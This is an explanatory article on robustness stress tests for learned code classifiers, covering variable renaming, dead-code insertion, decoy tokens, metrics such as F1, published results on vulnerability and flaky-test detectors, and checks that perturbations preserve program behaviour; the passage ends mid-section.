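# Robustness stress tests for learned classifiers: relative performance drop under semantics-preserving perturbations

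## What a stress test of a classifier measures

A robustness stress test measures how far a classifier's score on examples with known answers falls when a tester edits the examples in ways that should not change those answers. For classifiers of source code, the usual edits are renaming variables and adding code that never runs. Neither edit changes what a program does, so a function with a security flaw keeps its flaw, and a classifier that recognises such flaws should still recognise this one. If the score drops, the predictions depended on something other than the program's behaviour.

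Researchers call a defined edit of this kind a perturbation. A perturbation is semantics-preserving if it leaves the behaviour of a program or the meaning of a text unchanged, and label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. In code, a perturbation that has one of these properties usually has the other, but not always.

### Learned classifiers and spurious cues

A learned classifier uses a rule inferred from training examples to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a vulnerability detector predicts whether a function contains a security flaw, and a clone detector predicts whether two pieces of code do the same job. A flaky-test classifier predicts which automated software tests are flaky, meaning that they pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code.

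Developers normally train a classifier on one part of their labelled examples, the training set, and score it on another part, the test set. This exposes a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but not a bias that both parts share. Suppose the flaky tests in both sets contain the word "sleep" more often than the stable ones. A classifier that looks for "sleep" will then score well on both sets. The word is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but does not make the label true. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave such shared biases as a reason test scores may overestimate how well language classifiers work in practice. For vulnerability detectors, *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) identifies variable and library function names as likely cues.

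In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) measured how well a vulnerability detector can score using cues alone. They trained a simple classifier only on word counts, so it had no information about the order of statements or the structure of the code. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop. On BigVul, a widely used collection of functions, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 (a score between 0 and 1, explained below), against 0.96 for the best published technique. On a second collection, Devign, the scores were 0.62 and 0.68.

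The same researchers also read 300 functions labelled "vulnerable". Only 151 contained a flaw, and in every one of those the flaw depended on code outside the function, such as a caller that passes in a zero. The detectors were scoring well even though their inputs did not contain enough information to tell whether a function was vulnerable. Word counts did much worse on a third collection, DiverseVul, where they reached only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best technique. Risse and colleagues say they did not prove that the leading detectors rely on spurious cues, only that a detector can score well on these data by doing so. To find out whether a particular classifier relies on such cues, a tester has to examine that classifier, and a stress test is an easy way to start.

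### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Take a toy classifier that predicts "flaky" whenever the word "sleep" occurs anywhere in a test, and "stable" otherwise. A test set holds 100 tests, of which 20 are flaky. The word occurs in 15 of the flaky tests and in 10 of the stable ones, which gives this confusion table:

| | Predicted flaky | Predicted stable |
|---|---|---|
| Actually flaky | 15 | 5 |
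| Actually stable | 10 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, which here is (15 + 70) / 100, or 85%. That is only 5 percentage points more than the 80% a classifier would get by always predicting "stable".

Precision and recall concentrate on one class, here the flaky tests. Precision is the share of "flaky" predictions that are right, 15 / 25 or 60%. Recall is the share of flaky tests that the classifier finds, 15 / 20 or 75%. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

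F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. It gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, so it suits flaky tests. For the stable class, precision is 70 / 75 and recall is 70 / 80, which gives an F1 of about 0.90. Averaging this with the F1 of the flaky class gives a macro-F1 of about 0.78.

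### The expectation under test

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an input and *t* for a perturbation. If *t* leaves the label of *x* unchanged, the prediction should not change either:

*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

This equation does not include the correct label, so a tester can check it on unlabelled inputs by counting prediction flips, the cases where perturbing an input changes the classifier's prediction. A classifier that makes the same wrong prediction for both versions satisfies the equation. A drop in accuracy or F1 measures something slightly different, and calculating it requires labels.

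Here is a stable test that checks an addition, followed by two perturbed versions of it. The comments give the toy classifier's predictions.

```java
// Original: predicted stable
@Test void addsTwoNumbers() {
    int sum = calculator.add(2, 3);
    assertEquals(5, sum);
}

// Variable renamed: predicted flaky
@Test void addsTwoNumbers() {
    int sleep = calculator.add(2, 3);
    assertEquals(5, sleep);
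}

// Dead branch inserted: predicted flaky
@Test void addsTwoNumbers() {
    int sum = calculator.add(2, 3);
    if (false) { int sleep = 0; }
    assertEquals(5, sum);
}
```

All three versions run identically, but the classifier is wrong about two of them. Renaming can also remove a cue. *NeuroFlake* (2026), which presents a flaky-test classifier, shows a test that is flaky because of timing. Once renaming removes the time-related names, a baseline classifier labels the test non-flaky, although the test's logic has not changed.

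The change in the toy classifier's score depends heavily on the perturbation. Suppose "sleep" occurs only in variable names. If a tester replaces them all with neutral names such as `var0`, the classifier predicts "stable" for every test. If the tester instead adds the dead branch above to every test, the classifier predicts "flaky" for all of them.

| | Original tests | "sleep" renamed away | "sleep" added in dead code |
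|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% | 20% |
| Recall on flaky tests | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The classifier applies the same rule in every column, but its accuracy falls by 5 points under renaming and by 65 points under dead code, while its recall rises under dead code. The 5-point fall under renaming is the net effect of 25 changed predictions, 15 from correct to wrong and 10 from wrong to correct. Studies often report such a fall as a relative drop, which is the fall divided by the original score. In either form, the result depends on the classifier, the perturbation and the metric, so it means little if a report leaves one of them out.

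### From metamorphic testing to models of code

The idea comes from software engineering. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way of knowing the correct output, but many programs have none. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the outputs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that the path is the shortest, but if connections run both ways, swapping the start and the destination must give the same distance. If the distances differ, the program has a bug. Likewise, a program that solves a system of linear equations must give the same solution after a tester swaps two of the equations.

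The expectation that *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) is a rule of the same kind. One mismatch proves that a shortest-path program is faulty, but testers already know that a learned classifier makes mistakes, so they want to know how often the rule fails and for which edits.

Work on language introduced the name "stress test". *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of the field, credits it to *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), in which Naik, Ravichander and colleagues borrowed it from the engineering practice of running a system beyond its normal capacity. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Naik and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair. These words are always true, so they don't change the relation between the sentences,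 much as dead code doesn't change what a program does.

The model with the highest original accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, where random guessing gives 33%. Another model fell from 73.7% to 52.4%, so two models with nearly equal accuracy on the ordinary test set were 12.9 points apart on the stress test. The models predicted "neither" more often, rather than "contradiction" as the word "not" might lead one to expect, probably because the extra words made the two sentences less alike. The drop in accuracy showed that the added words mattered, but finding a likely reason required examining the errors. Some other tests in the suite don't check for an unchanged prediction, because they replace a word with its antonym and so create a new pair with a new correct label.

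Ribeiro and colleagues made the distinction explicit in CheckList, their method and software for testing language classifiers. An invariance test applies a label-preserving perturbation, and the classifier passes if its prediction stays the same. A directional test applies an edit that should move the prediction in a known way, such as adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline. One invariance test swapped place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed on 20.8% of the cases, and four other models failed on 6.4% to 14.8%.

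Large studies of code models began the same year. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Rabin and Alipour, 2020) applied seven perturbations to Java methods, producing about 4.1 million altered programs. It tested code2vec and code2seq, two neural networks that predict a method's name from its body. A follow-up, *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020), added a third network, GGNN, which also uses information about how data flows through a program. The follow-up left out one of the seven perturbations, the insertion of try-catch blocks. The earlier study had noted that this perturbation alters how a program handles errors.

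In the best-known example from this work, code2vec correctly names a method `compareTo`, but predicts `getCount` after one variable is renamed from `other` to `var0`. Overall, between 26% and 73% of predictions changed, depending on the network, the data and the perturbation. These figures overstate the practical damage, because initially wrong predictions changed more often than correct ones. Among initially correct predictions, 23% became wrong for code2vec and 20% for code2seq, but fewer than 5% for GGNN. Rabin and colleagues also found no clear correspondence between the share of changed predictions and the change in F1, so neither measure can replace the other.

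### The range of tests now in use

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies from 2019 to September 2024 and counts 121 different perturbations. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, dead code in 64.5%, and changes to control flow, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, in 58%. Edits to comments or to library calls appear in fewer than one study in ten. The reviewers attribute this largely to convenience, since renaming and dead code are easy to apply and unlikely to break a program. Most of what the field knows about robustness therefore concerns those two edits.

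Clone detection and method-name prediction are the most common tasks, at 29% of studies each, while vulnerability detection accounts for 13.5%. Java is the most studied language, with 33 studies, compared with 19 for Python and 14 for C. Terminology varies, and essentially the same procedure may appear as metamorphic testing, counterfactual examples or adversarial attack. Metrics vary even more. F1 and accuracy are common, but the reviewers found over 60 metric labels, many of them in only one or two papers, so results are hard to compare across studies.

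A perturbation can change a program's behaviour without changing the correct label. One perturbation in the review replaces a whole number in a program with another. This changes what the program computes, but a classifier that predicts variable types should still predict "integer".

More recent papers report results in the same way. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) perturbed spurious features in the inputs of five vulnerability detectors and found that recall fell by up to 29% for the detectors that represent code as a graph. *NeuroFlake* reports a macro-F1 drop of 4–6% under perturbations absent from its training, compared with 8–18.37% in earlier work on flaky tests.

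### Adversarial noise and new data

Stress tests of this kind differ from the better-known adversarial examples for image classifiers, in which an attacker changes pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, usually after calculating which changes will mislead the classifier most. Rabin and colleagues noted two differences: they did not search for damaging inputs, and their edits were plainly visible. Code perturbations are chosen to preserve a program's behaviour rather than its appearance, because the size of an edit to code is a poor guide to its importance. Renaming every variable can touch most lines without changing what the program does, while changing `<` to `<=` adds one character and can make the program write past the end of an array.

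The absence of a search is a less reliable dividing line, since many of the studies in the 2025 review search for the most damaging names or insertions. Such a search should produce larger drops than an edit the tester chose beforehand.

Testing on newly collected data comes closer to the conditions of actual use than a stress test does, but a poor result is harder to explain because so much changes at once. *What is the Vocabulary of Flaky Tests?* (2021) repeated earlier work that classified flaky tests by the words in them. The approach worked in the first part of the study but did poorly on another dataset. The classifier may have relied on spurious words. Or it may have lacked the information it needed, since about half of the flaky tests in that dataset were order-dependent. The outcome of such a test depends on which tests ran before it, and the code responsible often lies outside the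 test body. Renaming identifiers in the original data would have kept the projects, labels and causes of flakiness fixed, so any changed prediction could only have come from the names.

That control also limits what a stress test can detect, which is only reliance on features that its perturbations alter. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) describes two projects in which almost all the non-flaky examples shared the same piece of code, the repair that had removed the flakiness. In one of them, the line `Enums.iterations=0;` alone separated non-flaky from flaky versions. A classifier that relied on that line would be useless on any other project, but its score would stay the same if a tester renamed local variables or inserted ordinary dead code.

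## Renaming variables and inserting dead code

Renaming variables replaces names that the programmer chose, such as `sum` or `sleepTime`, but doesn't change calls to library functions. Inserting dead code leaves the original code unchanged and adds new code, which can include library calls. If a flaky-test classifier relies on the call `Thread.sleep`, renaming variables won't reveal that reliance, but inserting a dead branch that contains the call may.

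A tester also has to decide which names to replace, what to replace them with, and what dead code to insert and where. These choices can greatly change the size of the performance drop. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, random variable names lowered one detector's F1 by 0.02, while names chosen to mislead it lowered its F1 by 0.20.

### How to rename a variable

A renaming tool picks a declaration, such as `int cost`, and must change every use of that variable and nothing else. Tools first parse the program into a tree where each name is a separate item, because replacing text directly can damage other code. For example, replacing every letter `i` in a Java program would also change the keyword `int`. The tool must then check scope, because a declaration applies only within a region such as one loop or one method, so two items with the same name may belong to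 different variables.

The new name also has to be free. If another local variable already has it, the program may fail to compile or mix up two values. A subtler error is capture, where the new name takes over uses that referred to something else:

```java
// Original
class Cart {
    int total = 0;
    void add(int price, int count) {
        int cost = price * count;
        total = total + cost;
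    }
}

// "cost" renamed to "total"
class Cart {
    int total = 0;
    void add(int price, int count) {
        int total = price * count;
        total = total + total;
    }
}
```

In the original, the method updates the cart's running total. After the change, every `total` inside the method refers to the new local variable, which disappears when the method returns. The code still compiles, but the cart's total stays at zero. A renaming tool can avoid this by listing every name in scope before choosing a new one, then replacing the declaration and all its uses together.

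Local variables are the easiest to rename, because all their uses are within one function. Parameters are almost as easy, but renaming one breaks any Python call that passes it by name. Renaming a method requires updating every caller.

Studies also differ in how many names they replace. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced only the most frequent variable in each piece of code, and *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) replaced one identifier per program. The vulnerability study replaced variable names throughout each function. Replacing a single name leaves any cues in the others intact, so a small performance drop after that change is weaker evidence that a classifier ignores names.

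### What different replacement names test

Testers generally draw new names from one of four sources. Here is what each might do to a variable called `sleepTime` in a flaky test:

| Source of the new name | Example | Effect on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | `VAR_0` | Removes the meaning of the old name |
| Random string | `q7x2` | Removes the meaning and adds an unfamiliar name |
| Language model's suggestion | `waitTime` | Swaps in a plausible name, often with a similar meaning |
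| Names typical of another class | `sum` | Removes the old cue and adds a misleading one |

None of these renaming methods perfectly isolates the effect of variable names. `VAR_0` is an odd name, so a performance drop under placeholders may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Names suggested by a model can preserve the cue the classifier relies on. If `sleepTime` becomes `waitTime`, a classifier that looks for words about time can still find one, so an unchanged prediction is little evidence that it doesn't rely on names.

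The biggest difference between placeholders and misleading names is that misleading names can lower a score further. Placeholders lowered the accuracy of the toy "sleep" classifier only from 85% to 80%. If the tester instead names a variable `sleep` in every stable test and removes the word from every flaky one, the classifier's accuracy on the 100 tests falls to 0%.

The tester used the correct labels to choose those names, so the names always suggest the wrong answer. A classifier that ignored names would be unaffected, so the result is good evidence that this one relies on them. However, the result is a poor estimate of how the classifier would do on a new project, where the names are different but not chosen to mislead.

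ReCode compares the first three sources directly, although the models it tests write code rather than classify it. Wang and colleagues gave each model the first half of a correct Python solution and asked for the rest. They counted an answer as correct if the completed program passed its tests. For the natural names, they hid every occurrence of the variable, had CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, fill the gaps, and kept the suggestion with the highest total score. In their example, a string called `s` becomes `lines`. One of the other two renamers used `VAR_0`, and the other used a random mix of letters and digits, such as `z5`.

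The table gives relative drops in the share of problems solved, for two of the nine models. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems.

| Model and problems | CodeBERT's suggestion | `VAR_0` | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono, HumanEval | 5.6% | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| CodeGen-16B-mono, MBPP | 10.4% | 10.1% | 25.4% |
| InCoder-6B, HumanEval | 11.3% | 13.2% | 52.8% |
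| InCoder-6B, MBPP | 15.1% | 22.5% | 42.3% |

Random strings lowered performance the most for all nine models on both collections. The scoring exaggerates the gap between random strings and `VAR_0`, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that unfamiliar names are worse than missing information. Wang and colleagues made five versions of each problem with different random strings, and a model had to solve all five to get credit. Renaming to `VAR_0` gives the same result every time, so they needed only one version. A model that solved each random-string version with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would solve all five only 77% of the time.

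Natural names did not always lower performance. On MBPP, the share of problems GPT-J-6B solved rose from 17.6% to 20.7% with names suggested by CodeBERT. The original names in such exercises are often single letters, so the suggested names may sometimes be more informative.

### Names typical of the opposite class

The vulnerability study tested misleading variable names on three detectors, built from the code models CodeBERT, UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT. The researchers first tried random renaming, which barely lowered the scores. They then ranked the variable names in the training data by how often each occurred in vulnerable and in non-vulnerable functions. In vulnerable test functions, they replaced the variable names with names that were common in non-vulnerable training functions and never occurred in vulnerable ones. They did the reverse for non-vulnerable test functions.

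One example is a short function that allocates memory and, according to the researchers, leaks it. The CodeBERT detector gave it a 95% probability of being vulnerable. When the researchers renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 23%, even though the calls that allocate and free the memory were still there.

The next table shows F1 on the Devign and BigVul collections. The last column uses only the five most common names from the opposite class.

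| Detector and data | Original | Random names | Opposite-class names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CodeBERT, BigVul | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder, BigVul | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| GraphCodeBERT, BigVul | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

These detectors do use variable names, but a tester who tried only random names would probably conclude otherwise. The random-name column shows how much of the original score depends on the names, which is very little here, perhaps because library calls and other parts of the code provide the same cues. The opposite-class column shows how much names can affect predictions when they contradict the rest of the function. On BigVul they strongly affect predictions, but GraphCodeBERT lost only 4 points on Devign, so the dependence also varies between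 detectors and datasets.

*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* concludes that more common names reduce performance more, but its figures support this only roughly. For UniXcoder on Devign, F1 was 0.52 when the new names came from the 100 most common, 0.56 for the top 20 and 0.52 for the top 5. The top 5 list cannot give distinct names to more than five variables, and the paper does not explain what happens in functions that have more. Giving two variables the same name can change what a function does, and part of the drop would then not measure robustness.

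### Which identifier the tester renames

Which identifier is renamed can matter as much as the new name it is given. Rabbi and Yang tested this on program repair, in which a model receives a faulty program and writes a corrected version. They used small Java programs with planted bugs and five models that other researchers had fine-tuned for repair, two versions of PLBART and three of CodeT5. Each model produced ten candidate patches per bug, and a bug counted as fixed if at least one patch passed all the tests.

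Rabbi and Yang used the same method to find all the new names. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT proposed candidates that suited the context, and a similarity score selected one. Even so, the results were very different:

| Identifier renamed | Programs tested | Relative change in bugs fixed, across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Local variable | 100 | −50.5% to −57.31% |
| Method | 149 | −3.11% to −8.03% |
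| Parameter | 162 | −5.91% to +4.65% |

For CodeT5-base, renaming one local variable lowered the share of bugs fixed from 24.81% to 12.28%, while renaming one parameter lowered it only from 24.77% to 24.41%. Both sets of new names came from the same method, so odd-looking names can't explain the difference. The original scores are almost equal, so the programs with local variables don't seem to have been harder to fix.

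Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models use patterns in identifiers to find the faulty line, and that renaming local variables disrupts this. They offer no firm explanation for why renaming parameters has so little effect, so it is hard to know whether the result would carry over to classifiers. A repair model has to write the new name correctly in its patch, so it can identify the bug and still fail, whereas a vulnerability detector only has to output a label. The figures show that "renaming" is too vague a description of a stress test, since these models would appear robust if only parameters were renamed but fragile if only local variables were.

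### Where dead code can go

To insert dead code, a tool chooses a place between two statements, a way of making the new code harmless and something to write in it. It must also avoid declaring a name that the program already uses. This example puts the word "sleep" into a stable test in four ways:

```java
class CalculatorTest {
    // Uncalled method
    void pause() throws Exception { Thread.sleep(100); }

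    @Test void addsTwoNumbers() throws Exception {
        // Comment: Thread.sleep(100)
        int sleep = 100;                     // Unused variable
        if (false) { Thread.sleep(100); }    // Unreachable branch
        int sum = calculator.add(2, 3);
        assertEquals(5, sum);
    }
}
```

An unreachable branch is the most flexible form of dead code because it can hold any code that compiles, including calls that would slow down or crash the program if they ran. However, `if (false)` rarely occurs in real code, so a classifier could learn to ignore the code inside such a branch without learning anything more general about which code can run.

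A line that declares an unused variable does run, but nothing depends on its result. It looks more natural because programmers often leave such variables behind. However, computing the variable's value must be harmless. For example, `int sleep = 100;` is safe, but calling `Thread.sleep(100)` would delay the test.

An uncalled method can also contain almost any code, but it tests a classifier only if it is part of the classifier's input. Many vulnerability and flaky-test classifiers take one function at a time as input. Adding a method elsewhere in the class doesn't change that input, so the score would stay the same and look like perfect robustness.

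Comments are the safest insertion because the compiler ignores them, but a developer may remove them all before passing code to the classifier. If the classifier does read comments, a prediction changed by one is harder to criticise than a prediction changed by a call inside `if (false)`, which never runs. Comments often describe what code does, so a person might reasonably pay attention to them.

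*NeuroFlake* uses several of these places at once. Its training examples contain misleading words in unreachable blocks, exception handlers that never run, strings, comments and print statements. Print statements are not strictly dead code, because they run and produce output. One of the paper's test perturbations uses `while(false)`, which the Java compiler rejects.

### What to write in dead code

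The simplest dead code to insert is neutral filler, such as an unused number. If filler alone lowers the score, the classifier is sensitive to extra text or structure, whatever the words mean. HEJ-Robust includes a similar perturbation that prints the word "log" at the start of a method, although this line does run. Its effect on the five repair models ranged from a fall of 9.73% to a rise of 1.59%, much smaller than the effect of renaming a local variable.

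A tester can also insert copies of nearby statements as dead code. This adds no new vocabulary, so a classifier that only checks which words are present would give the same prediction. A classifier that counts words or uses their order might change its prediction. Copying therefore helps separate the effect of new words from the effect of extra code.

Wang and colleagues did this with a tool that copies a neighbouring statement into an `if` block that never runs or a loop that repeats zero times. The inserted code caused by far the largest drops of any change they made to the code itself. The share of problems solved fell by 68% to 77% of its original value on HumanEval and by 90% to 95% on MBPP. As with random names, a model had to succeed on five versions of each problem.

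These figures are weak evidence about classifiers, because the models had to continue the code, which classifiers don't do. Wang and colleagues found that dead code was especially harmful right before the point where the model started writing. In one case, the tool inserted a loop containing `return ret`, and the model added only an empty line, apparently because the function already looked finished. Copied statements can also be invalid in their new place. In the paper's illustration, a `break` ends up outside any loop, which Python does not allow.

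Decoy tokens are words typical of one class, placed where they have no effect on the program. They are the dead-code counterpart of opposite-class variable names, but they can include library calls. In the vulnerability study, the researchers ranked library calls by how often they occurred in each class of the training data. They took the 100 most common calls in non-vulnerable functions, excluded those also frequent in vulnerable ones, and inserted calls from the remainder into vulnerable test functions. They also inserted calls typical of vulnerable functions into non-vulnerable ones. Each function got five blocks at random positions, with five different calls in each block and a condition that kept the block from running.

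| Detector and data | Original F1 | Random dead code | Opposite-class calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| CodeBERT, BigVul | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| UniXcoder, BigVul | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| GraphCodeBERT, BigVul | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Random dead code lowered performance by at most 2 points, while misleading calls lowered it by 9 to 29. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the detectors react to particular words rather than to dead code in general. On BigVul, the calls also lowered performance much more than the variable names did.

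The comparison would be stronger if both kinds of dead code were the same length. Twenty-five calls are a lot to add to a short function, and the performance drop grew with the number of calls and the number of places they were inserted. The paper calls the control random dead code but doesn't give its length. Part of the gap may therefore come from the amount of text added, which can lower a score regardless of what the text contains.

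### Choosing decoy tokens

A tester needs a way to find words that a classifier is likely to use. One option is to look for words that occur unusually often in one class of the training data. *NeuroFlake* does this with a standard statistic, chi-squared, which compares how many tests in a class contain a word with how many would contain it if the word had nothing to do with the class:

χ² = (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

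Here *O* is the observed number and *E* is the expected number. In the toy data, "sleep" occurs in 25 of 100 tests, and 20 of the 100 are flaky. If the word were unrelated to flakiness, about 5 flaky tests would contain it. Instead, 15 do, so the value is (15 − 5)² / 5 = 20. If "assert" occurs in 80 of the tests, including 16 flaky ones, the expected number is also 16 and the value is 0.

NeuroFlake keeps a word only if the association is statistically significant and the word occurs in at least three projects, which filters out names specific to one project. Its top words for tests that wait too briefly for a background task include "sleep", "thread" and "await". The system gives these words to its classifier as extra information, and the same calculation can also supply decoys for a stress test.

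Statistics about the data show which cues are available, but not which ones a particular classifier has learned. Attribution scores help identify the learned cues by estimating how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributed to a trained classifier's prediction. Rahman, Dutta and Shi used these scores to test FlakyLens, a classifier they presented in 2025. FlakyLens is a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT that reads a test and predicts either one of five causes of flakiness or "non-flaky".

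The researchers computed attribution scores for the tokens in each test, identified the most influential tokens for each cause of flakiness, and inserted them into tests with a different cause. For example, they added "sleep" to tests whose flakiness had nothing to do with waiting. Rahman's *Research Statement* reports a macro-F1 of 65.8% on the original tests and a drop of up to 18.4 points after the changes, more than a quarter of the original score. *NeuroFlake* gives the drop as 18.37 points, attributes it to dead code, and reports a drop of 10.98 points for renaming variables.

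The drop of 18.37 points is the largest, not a typical one, and it comes from decoys tailored to FlakyLens. Another classifier might rely on different words, so it could do well on the same perturbed tests and still be just as easy to mislead with other decoys.

Rahman concludes that the classifier relies on the planted tokens. That seems right, but the same tokens can be valid cues in ordinary tests. A common cause of flakiness is a test that sleeps for a fixed time and then checks a result that may not be ready. There, the call to `Thread.sleep` is part of the fault, and a good classifier should use it. The classifier is wrong to treat the call the same way when it can't run. A variable name never causes flakiness, even if it is `sleep`. Decoys that contain library calls therefore test whether a classifier can tell live code from dead code, while misleading variable names test whether it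 uses words that should never matter.

### Combining renaming and dead code

Applying both perturbations to the same input can lower performance by more than the sum of their separate drops. The vulnerability study added misleading calls and then replaced the variable names. On Devign, UniXcoder lost 11 points with the five most common names alone, 29 with the calls alone, and 41 with both. CodeBERT lost 9 points with each perturbation alone and 28 with both on the same dataset.

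Misleading calls alone lowered GraphCodeBERT's F1 on Devign from 0.62 to 0.47. When the researchers also replaced the variable names with ones from the 100 most common in the opposite class, F1 was 0.59, so the two changes together did less damage than the calls alone. The paper concludes that the combination degrades the detectors further and does not discuss this exception.

Renaming and dead code can also affect different classes. *NeuroFlake* reports separate F1 scores for each cause of flakiness, using a version of its classifier that had seen perturbed examples in training:

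| Cause of flakiness | Original | Renaming | Dead code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on time | 66.67% | 61.30% | 54.85% | 51.72% |
| Dependence on test order | 67.39% | 55.51% | 59.54% | 53.41% |
| Concurrency | 29.09% | 31.58% | 32.14% | 30.99% |

The perturbations affected the classes differently, which an average over all classes would hide. Dead code hurt classification more than renaming did for time-dependent tests, but less for order-dependent ones. The score for concurrency rose slightly under every perturbation, but the dataset has only 37 such tests, so a few changed predictions could account for the rise.

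## Checking that a perturbation keeps the meaning and the label

A drop in score counts against a classifier only if the perturbed inputs still have their original labels. Suppose a faulty renaming tool adds or removes a security flaw in 5 of every 100 functions. A perfect vulnerability detector would give those functions their new, correct labels, but a tester still scoring against the old labels would count them as errors and report a 5-point drop.

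### How often published perturbations fail

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications with 94 different perturbations, all supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. They wanted to reuse some of them on the C functions in Devign. Four of the publications shared code for several perturbations that work on C, which gave them 39 to implement. For each one, they read up to 20 perturbed functions, stopping if they found an error. They found a function whose behaviour had changed for 23 of the 39, which left 16 usable perturbations.

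A single bad function was enough to exclude a perturbation, so some of the 23 may fail only rarely, and their exclusion doesn't mean that most perturbed inputs in published studies are wrong. Some tools also ran on code their developers hadn't planned for. For example, some Devign functions contain assembly code, which the RoPGen project's renaming tool wasn't designed to handle.

The remaining 16 may have faults too, as Hort and colleagues acknowledge. If a perturbation corrupts one function in 20, a check of 20 random functions will miss the problem 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

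One of the faults they describe came from moving a variable's declaration into a loop. Here is a small version of it:

```c
// Original
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 1;

// Declaration moved into the first loop
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 1;
```

After the change, `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop refers to a variable that is no longer in scope. The edit would have been safe if the function had only one loop.

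### A loop conversion that compiles and fails

Nine of the 28 publications turn `for` loops into `while` loops. The usual recipe is to move the first part of the loop header in front of the loop and the update, such as `i++`, to the end of the body. This code adds up the numbers in an array and skips the negative ones:

```java
// Original
for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
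    sum += a[i];
}

// Converted by the usual recipe
int i = 0;
while (i < a.length) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

In Java, `continue` ends the current pass through the loop and starts the next one. A `for` loop still runs its update between passes, but in the `while` version the update is an ordinary statement at the end of the body, so `continue` skips it. With the array {3, −1, 4}, the original gives 7, but the converted loop never increases `i` after reaching −1 and runs forever.

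The converted code compiles, and it gives the right answer for any array without negative numbers. Xu, Deng and colleagues (*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, 2026) use this case to explain why matching a code pattern isn't enough. A conversion tool must either run the update before each `continue` or leave such loops unchanged.

### Dead code that Java rejects

*NeuroFlake* uses `while(false) { Thread.sleep(100); }` as a perturbation and describes it as semantically equivalent to the same call inside `if(false)`, but Java treats the two differently.

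Under the Java Language Specification (Oracle, *Chapter 14. Blocks, Statements, and Patterns*), `while (false) { x=3; }` is a compile-time error because `x=3;` is unreachable, but the same assignment inside `if (false)` is legal. Java makes this exception so that programmers can switch off every `if (DEBUG)` block by setting a constant such as `DEBUG` to false. A tester can still insert a dead loop by using a variable as the loop condition, as Xu and colleagues do with `boolean z=false; while(z){}`.

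The call to `Thread.sleep` creates a second problem, even inside `if (false)`. It can throw an `InterruptedException`, which is a checked exception. Gosling, Joy and colleagues (2013), in *The Java® Language Specification, Java SE 7 Edition, Fourth Edition*, give the rule that a method must either handle a checked exception or list it in its `throws` clause. Code that does neither will not compile, as Oracle's Java documentation states. Many test methods already declare `throws Exception`, so the insertion works there. Elsewhere the tester has to add a handler:

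```java
if (false) {
    try { Thread.sleep(100); } catch (InterruptedException e) { }
}
```

This version is valid, but it also adds the words "try", "catch" and "InterruptedException", which may affect the classifier as well.

A text-based classifier still gives a prediction for code that doesn't compile, and a change in that prediction still shows sensitivity to the inserted words. But the tester can't claim that the program's behaviour stayed the same, because the perturbed version isn't a valid program. This fault is probably minor here, since a programmer would read the block as dead code. The loop conversion is more serious because it produces a working program with different behaviour and possibly a different label.

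### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

The first check happens before the edit, when a tool tests applicability conditions such as "the loop contains no `continue`" or "no other variable in scope has the new name". These conditions can prevent any fault that the tool's developer anticipated, but no others.

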